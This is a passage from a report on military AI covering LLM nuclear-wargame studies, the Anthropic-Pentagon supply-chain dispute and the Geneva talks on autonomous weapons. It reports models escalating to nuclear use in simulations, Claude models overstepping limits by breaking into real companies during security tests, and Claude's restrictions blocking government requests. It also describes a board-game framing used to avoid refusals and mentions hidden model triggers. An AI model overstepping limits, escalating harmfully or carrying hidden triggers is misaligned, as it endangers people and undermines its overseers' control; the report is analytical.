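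The rules can't explain all of the models' behavior, though. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute about an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. With a deadline, the median of its most severe moves rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and behave very differently in another. The games with deadlines also used more threatening scenarios, so the deadline may not account for all of the change.

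### One model in three tests

Two other studies published in 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, the models advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose from five responses. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate.

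| Test | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Nuclear use or a threat of strategic attack in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Nuclear use or a threat of strategic attack in every game |
| Touchent | A nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

The rows count different things, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who read only the first row or only the last would have badly misjudged the model. Touchent told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win, and presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. An official who asked directly might well get a refusal, which the board game version would not show.

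Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, can also affect whether a model launches. In one of Touchent's situations, the country is already winning and has no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in any language.

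Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to argue against Rivera and colleagues. They repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation strategies before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

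Elbaum and Panter showed that Rivera and colleagues had measured what models do without much guidance. But they scored only escalation, so a country that gave in to every demand would have done very well on their measure. If a few dozen words can make a model less likely to escalate, a few dozen others can probably make it more likely to, and a real crisis would include many words of that kind.

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports similar inconsistency when five older models wrote their advice in their own words.

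Models' choices also varied with the country they advised. In the Jensen study, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the two countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. An informal test of newer models found a difference that is harder to justify. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play both sides of the same crisis. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not favour some nationalities over others, and one person's blog experiment is weak evidence.

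### Training texts and imaginary stakes

Nobody has established why models escalate. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own AI-played wargame, make this their main complaint in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Rivera and colleagues suspected the training texts, because international relations scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Touchent similarly suggests that the Japanese results may reflect the many everyday Japanese words tied to the atomic bombings. Both ideas are plausible, but neither study could inspect the training data. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that later training matters at least as much as the texts.

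A model also loses nothing in a simulated war. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain the American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack anything like it. The experts in the Taiwan game weren't in danger either, so comparing models with them doesn't show whether fear makes a difference. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, but the models may not have treated the consequences as real. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

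### Advising and deciding

In these games a model's choice mostly takes effect at once, but Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Officials can overrule a model that only advises, but Rivera and colleagues worried that they might come to follow the advice with little thought, as the officers who described Lavender said they had done with its lists. None of the three main studies tested how leaders respond to a model's advice, and Jensen and colleagues list that as future work.

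An official who asks a language model a question once sees only one of the answers it might have given. If the model would recommend a nuclear threat one time in five, asking once has a 20% chance of revealing this, while asking the same question five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5). Asking again is easy, and disagreement between the answers would be a useful warning. But an official could also keep asking until the model recommends what the official already wanted. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of wargames run by language models, and argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

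### Less time to think

If a model escalates against its user's wishes, that is an accident. The Taiwan game is the closest example. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, including avoiding an escalating crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. It may have given too much weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. Payne's models mostly did what their game rewarded. If a government told a model to win and forgot to mention what damage to avoid, the result would be a case of negative side effects, the first problem on the 2016 list. Clearer instructions and better testing should reduce such accidents.

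The other worry doesn't require a faulty model. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present systems could speed up a spiral of escalation and flood leaders with information. The effect of speed fits in one line:

time to think = time from first warning to impact − time to recognise the attack − time to carry out a response

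Suppose a government has 10 minutes from the first warning of an attack. It needs 3 minutes to recognise the attack and 4 to respond, which leaves its leaders 3 minutes to think. Software that cuts recognition to 1 minute and the response to 2 gives them 7. But if the rival buys the same software and can then strike within 5 minutes of the first warning, the leaders have 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 minutes, less than they started with. The rival's leaders are in the same position. This risk is structural because a government that slows down its own attack gives its rival more time and gains none for itself.

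In a hypothetical false alarm, countries A and B are in a tense dispute when scientists in B launch a research rocket near the border.

| Minutes after launch | If officers respond | If software responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A's radar correctly reports a rocket | A's radar correctly reports a rocket |
| 0:10 | A's duty officer phones a supervisor | A's software moves missile launchers out of their sheds, where they are easy targets |
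| 0:40 | The supervisor asks for a second radar reading | B's software detects the launchers and jams A's radar |
| 1:10 | The officers wait for the reading | A's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires on the jammers |
| 1:40 | The second radar confirms the rocket, and A's troops go on alert | B's software fires on the launchers |
| 4:00 | The rocket turns out to sea | The rocket turns out to sea, and both armies have lost soldiers |
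| 9:00 | A clerk finds the launch notice that B sent last week | A clerk finds the notice, but each government now has a real attack to answer |

In the automated version, the radar readings are correct and both programs follow their orders. A's only error is about what B intends. The officers might have made the same error for the first four minutes, but they had not yet fired when the rocket turned.

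Officers can panic, and software could have found the launch notice in a second if someone had connected it to the right database. Automating the checks would help here, as it might have in Minab. But engineers can only automate checks they have thought of, and every extra pause leaves less time to respond if the attack is real. A country can accept a pause much more easily if the other side has one too.

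### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. It is a political statement, with no treaty or means of checking compliance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some promise of this kind.

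The promise from 2026 is broader, but there is less evidence for it. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A News International article with nearly the same title (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", short for super intelligence. It is unclear whether that term covers the image recognition in a cheap drone.

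No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes a more general phrase from China's account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Udinmwen also says the agreement covers "major" military decisions, whereas Bessent said "any", and there is no text to settle which is right.

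Even if kept, the two promises require little, because neither covers how much time people get to decide. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is involved in the decision, and a president with two minutes to think still controls the nuclear weapons. An earlier agreement might help more with time. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A call through such a channel could have identified the research rocket in the first version of the false alarm, but in the second, someone would have had to call and get an answer within 70 seconds.

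## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

Like governments, the companies that build AI can limit its military use, by refusing to sell it for some purposes, though they don't always keep to those limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

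A year later the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two limits it had set, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. By December 2026 one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. The terms for military users allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

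These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

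Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

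### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

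On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

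The United States attacked Iran the following day, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, which called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

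### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes but rules out domestic mass surveillance. It also bars the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and OpenAI runs its own safety software. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days earlier.

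In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was a rival writing in anger, but OpenAI's limit on weapons does look weaker than Anthropic's, because it depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack and which the Pentagon can rewrite. But OpenAI kept some influence over how the military uses its models, while Anthropic lost most of its own.

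### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which use different definitions and send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement provision that Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report on cyber risks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
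| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

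A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act and must do so in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

On 26 March, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252 until she could decide the case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

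In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

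Whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon installed it mattered in both courts. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then raised a narrower concern, that a future version might arrive with hidden changes.

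The D.C. Circuit accepted this worry. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion in case No. 26-1049, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do every time it trains a new version, and that this can count as manipulating a product to deny its function. Good intentions do not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", so it could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version.

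*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. But a refusal that only annoys a health researcher could endanger a military unit under fire.

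Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. The law, she said, does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

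Congress wrote both laws with security failures in mind. Anthropic's case was unusual because the company, the supposed attacker, had announced its limits in the contract. Henderson's reading seems closer to that purpose, but the majority can point to the broader wording Congress chose in 2018.

### Where the rulings conflict

The rulings are compatible because a company can meet the broad definition of a risk without meeting the narrow one. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but civilian agencies may use it, and so may contractors in their other business.

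Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the designation. Their different definitions don't explain this disagreement, since both relied on the order of events to decide the question. Lin observed that the two limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Katsas observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints that part of Katsas's opinion.

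The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's final refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Lin therefore relied on other evidence. Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Katsas thought that such rhetoric seldom shows whether an official act is lawful, and that Hegseth's post was mainly about the missing contract term. The courts were also judging different acts, and a ban on all business with Anthropic looks more like punishment than a decision to remove its software from military systems does.

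A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because the designation under the 2018 act was still in force. But the government as a whole has not treated the company as a saboteur. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

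On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

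The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse's evidence is that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

### What better models would change

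Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about accidents. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based the proposed limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing military operations. Later events gave this concern some support. The Claude models that broke into real companies during security tests in 2026 misjudged what environment they were in and kept going, and a weapon that did the same could kill people.

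But an objection based on unreliability no longer holds if the models improve enough. If a later Claude attacked the wrong target half as often as soldiers do in realistic tests, concern about accidents would be a reason to use it, as Ronald Arkin has argued about robots in general. Anthropic doesn't appear to have named an error rate at which it would lift the limit. The Pentagon could fairly complain that it couldn't know what would satisfy the company, and that the military can judge better because it sees how Claude performs on real missions.

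Amodei also had a reason for the limit that would still apply if the models stopped making errors. His January 2026 essay discussed autonomous weapons together with surveillance and called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This concern is similar to the 2015 open letter's worry about weapons that work as intended. If Claude became accurate enough for combat, Anthropic would have to either drop the limit or defend it with this argument.

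Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mostly about misuse, and it gets stronger as models improve. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to profile one person from records that the government may lawfully buy. Profiling 330 million Americans would take about 1.3 million analysts a full year, so no agency would try. If a model can build each profile for ten cents, profiling everyone costs 33 million dollars. The law is the same in both cases, but mass surveillance no longer requires the labour that made it impractical. Anthropic's other point, that Claude might collect more than its user intended, is about accidents. Better engineering could fix that problem, but the main objection would remain.

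A clause permitting "any lawful use" already excludes illegal surveillance, so the dispute is about uses that are legal today but that Anthropic thinks should be illegal. The Pentagon can reply that closing such gaps in the law is Congress's job, and that a company that dislikes the law should lobby to change it.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can hold both to the law, but nobody elected Amodei. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that "the President and the Secretary of War" must decide how to balance the risks. The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are sensible, because another company may claim the same right to impose foolish ones, such as refusing to help defend a country whose government has fined it. A company's principles can also change with its owners or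 its market, as Google's did.

A commander who uses software from five suppliers might also have to remember five sets of rules in the middle of a battle. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered in December to allow exceptions to one of its limits if the Pentagon phoned for permission in real time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but having to phone for permission would be hard to accept during an attack. In the opinion quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

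The claim that such a supplier is a risk also has some technical support. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them like hardware. Anthropic's own research on hidden triggers in models supports this concern. A company with strong convictions about how its product should be used might have more reason than others to plant such a trigger.

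But every supplier of large models could do this, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. The government's remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, for which there was little evidence. The company had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In the most troubling incident, an executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

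Anthropic argues that a seller may decline to sell. It never claimed a right to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, and it accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its restrictions can be compared to a manufacturer's warning to an air force not to fire a missile below a certain temperature. Such a warning passes on what the manufacturer knows about its product, and few people would call it a veto. The comparison is imperfect because an air force can ignore the warning in an emergency, while a contract that forbids the use leaves no such choice.

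The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish the company that refused. A supplier can hardly negotiate if refusing means being treated as a threat. "Elected government" also includes Congress, which has written few limits on military AI into law. Until Congress adds more, "any lawful use" leaves the rules for autonomous weapons largely to the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's own directive. The draft rules that the Senate committee approved in June would answer the democratic objection better than a company's terms or a defence secretary's memo. Polls during the dispute suggest the American public has no settled view on whether companies should set such limits.

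Company limits are also a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to its limits, and when it insisted on them, the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. One company's refusal changes little while its rivals are willing to sell, which makes the problem partly structural. A refusal by all the leading companies could matter more, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that less likely. If the ruling stands, any company that insists on similar limits risks losing its other military business as well as the contract it is negotiating.

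## The Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

A company that refuses to supply AI for autonomous weapons may lose the contract to a rival. If an army gives up such weapons alone, it may lose soldiers to an enemy that still has these weapons. A treaty could in principle bind both sides. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

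### One objection is enough

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework to which states have added protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

With so many parties, even rare objections make agreement unlikely. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. With a 2% chance each, it would fall to about 8%. In practice, governments influence each other, and diplomats remove objections in advance, often by deleting whatever someone dislikes.

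A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government that vetoes negotiations is blocking a rule it could simply decline to accept. It may still have a reason to do so, because a popular protocol would make its weapons look illegitimate and might put off buyers. The usual defence of consensus is that rules accepted by the main military powers are worth more than strict rules that those powers ignore. But consensus has produced few rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, notes that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A 2003 protocol deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

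### Twelve years to a draft

The first meetings on autonomous weapons were informal. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, later took over. In November 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the diplomats were writing parts of a document without knowing whether it would become a treaty or a list of recommendations.

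The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. At six hours a day, that is less than an hour and a half per state, although the chair also held many informal consultations.

The draft defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. On 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so a weapon's purpose and main function don't matter. Under the Pentagon's definitions, Anduril's Altius drone can remain semi-autonomous if its orders require an operator's approval. On in den Bosch's reading, the drone would probably be autonomous if it can carry out a mission alone.

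He also clarified that "specific group of targets", a phrase the Pentagon uses too, means a group that the attack's planners have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses objects from a general class is autonomous. On this reading, drones that hunt for individual tanks after their target formation has scattered are choosing their own targets.

### Bans for some weapons and limits for the rest

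Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes the version favoured by the International Committee of the Red Cross. States would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all others.

| Weapon | Tier | Reason or rule |
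|---|---|---|
| A drone that retrains itself in flight, so its users can't tell what it will attack next | Ban | Nobody can anticipate or limit its effects |
| A border gun that fires at anyone who approaches | Ban | It targets people directly |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Limits | The crew sets the area and can switch it off |
| A drone that searches for enemy radars | Limits | It may search only a set area, for a set time, and make a set number of attacks |

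The expert group's draft was weaker. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. Most of this is already illegal with any weapon. The draft doesn't ban weapons that target people, so the border gun could be lawful under it.

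The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) accepted the latest draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering fighters. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

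The second was a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. A civilian bus may be a lawful target in the morning, when it carries soldiers to the front, but full of commuters by the afternoon. The longer a weapon searches by itself, the more likely it is to attack on outdated information. The limit would also have ruled out the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, which were at most military by use. The December draft had restricted the weapons to "military objects", but by July that restriction was gone.

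### What the text lost in September

The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or to ethical considerations. It also drops references to design and development, and narrows its scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the changes.

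Earlier drafts and the debates support most of this, but the four technical terms had a complicated history. The December draft contains none of them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January some participants asked for earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability to be restored. By July all four terms were in the draft as requirements. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch kept the disputed terms on 3 September and added an explanation of what they required. They must have been removed in the last two days of the talks.

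Two other accounts fit this sequence. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The group repeatedly considered the words "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on them, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Rain Liivoja, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

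The wording on ethics was more modest. The December draft asked states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command, but did not specify those considerations. In den Bosch's summary of the final report mentions law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not ethics. This omission is consistent with Human Rights Watch's account.

The four technical terms describe ways to prevent accidents:

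- Predictability means that users can tell in advance how the weapon will behave.
- Reliability means that it behaves that way consistently.
- Explainability means that people can find out why it chose a target.
- Traceability means that they can reconstruct the data and software behind that choice.

In the earlier example of the bus mistaken for a military lorry, testing the system's predictability in winter might have revealed the problem before anyone died. Investigators could have learned from traceable records that the training pictures were all taken in summer.

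The ethical question is whether an autonomous weapon is acceptable even when it makes no mistakes. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would object to a drone that passed all four technical tests. So the September cuts removed language about two concerns, and restoring the four technical terms would address only one of them.

Diplomats disagreed about how useful the technical terms were. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain said on 2 September that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though it was willing to keep some of this language. Ukraine, whose army uses AI-guided drones, supported predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want both. Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently",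 but neither word specifies an acceptable error rate.

Liivoja distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A drone that always attacks the first large vehicle it sees is technically predictable. But if its commander doesn't know who will drive down the road, nobody can predict whom it will kill, so it is operationally unpredictable. Armies also want their weapons to be unpredictable to the enemy, which is compatible with predictability if "predictable" means predictable to the weapon's own users. Liivoja recommends that a future instrument spell out what predictability requires instead of just using the word.

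The final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which covers some of the same points. But in den Bosch had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The removed paragraph came closest to addressing the concern in the 2015 open letter about the spread of such weapons.

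### The Review Conference in November

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in the week of 16 November to decide what to do with the group's report. Seven states campaigned hardest for a binding treaty: Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium. According to Bot Mutiny, they wanted to negotiate it within one year.

They had a majority behind them, though its size depends on which states are counted. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its members. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots in the middle of the conference, also includes states that were only open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. The Guardian wrote that more than 100 states were pushing for a new law.

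The conference didn't agree to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's and NPR's reports on the week. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations throughout, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. In the final hours Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

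Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report says the treaty talks collapsed because of Russian objections. Jurist blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. These accounts are compatible, because under consensus one persistent objector can block a decision while other reluctant governments stay quiet. Russia's obstruction is the best documented, but a treaty mandate might still have failed without it, because the American proposal was incompatible with one and Turkey had already stated in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

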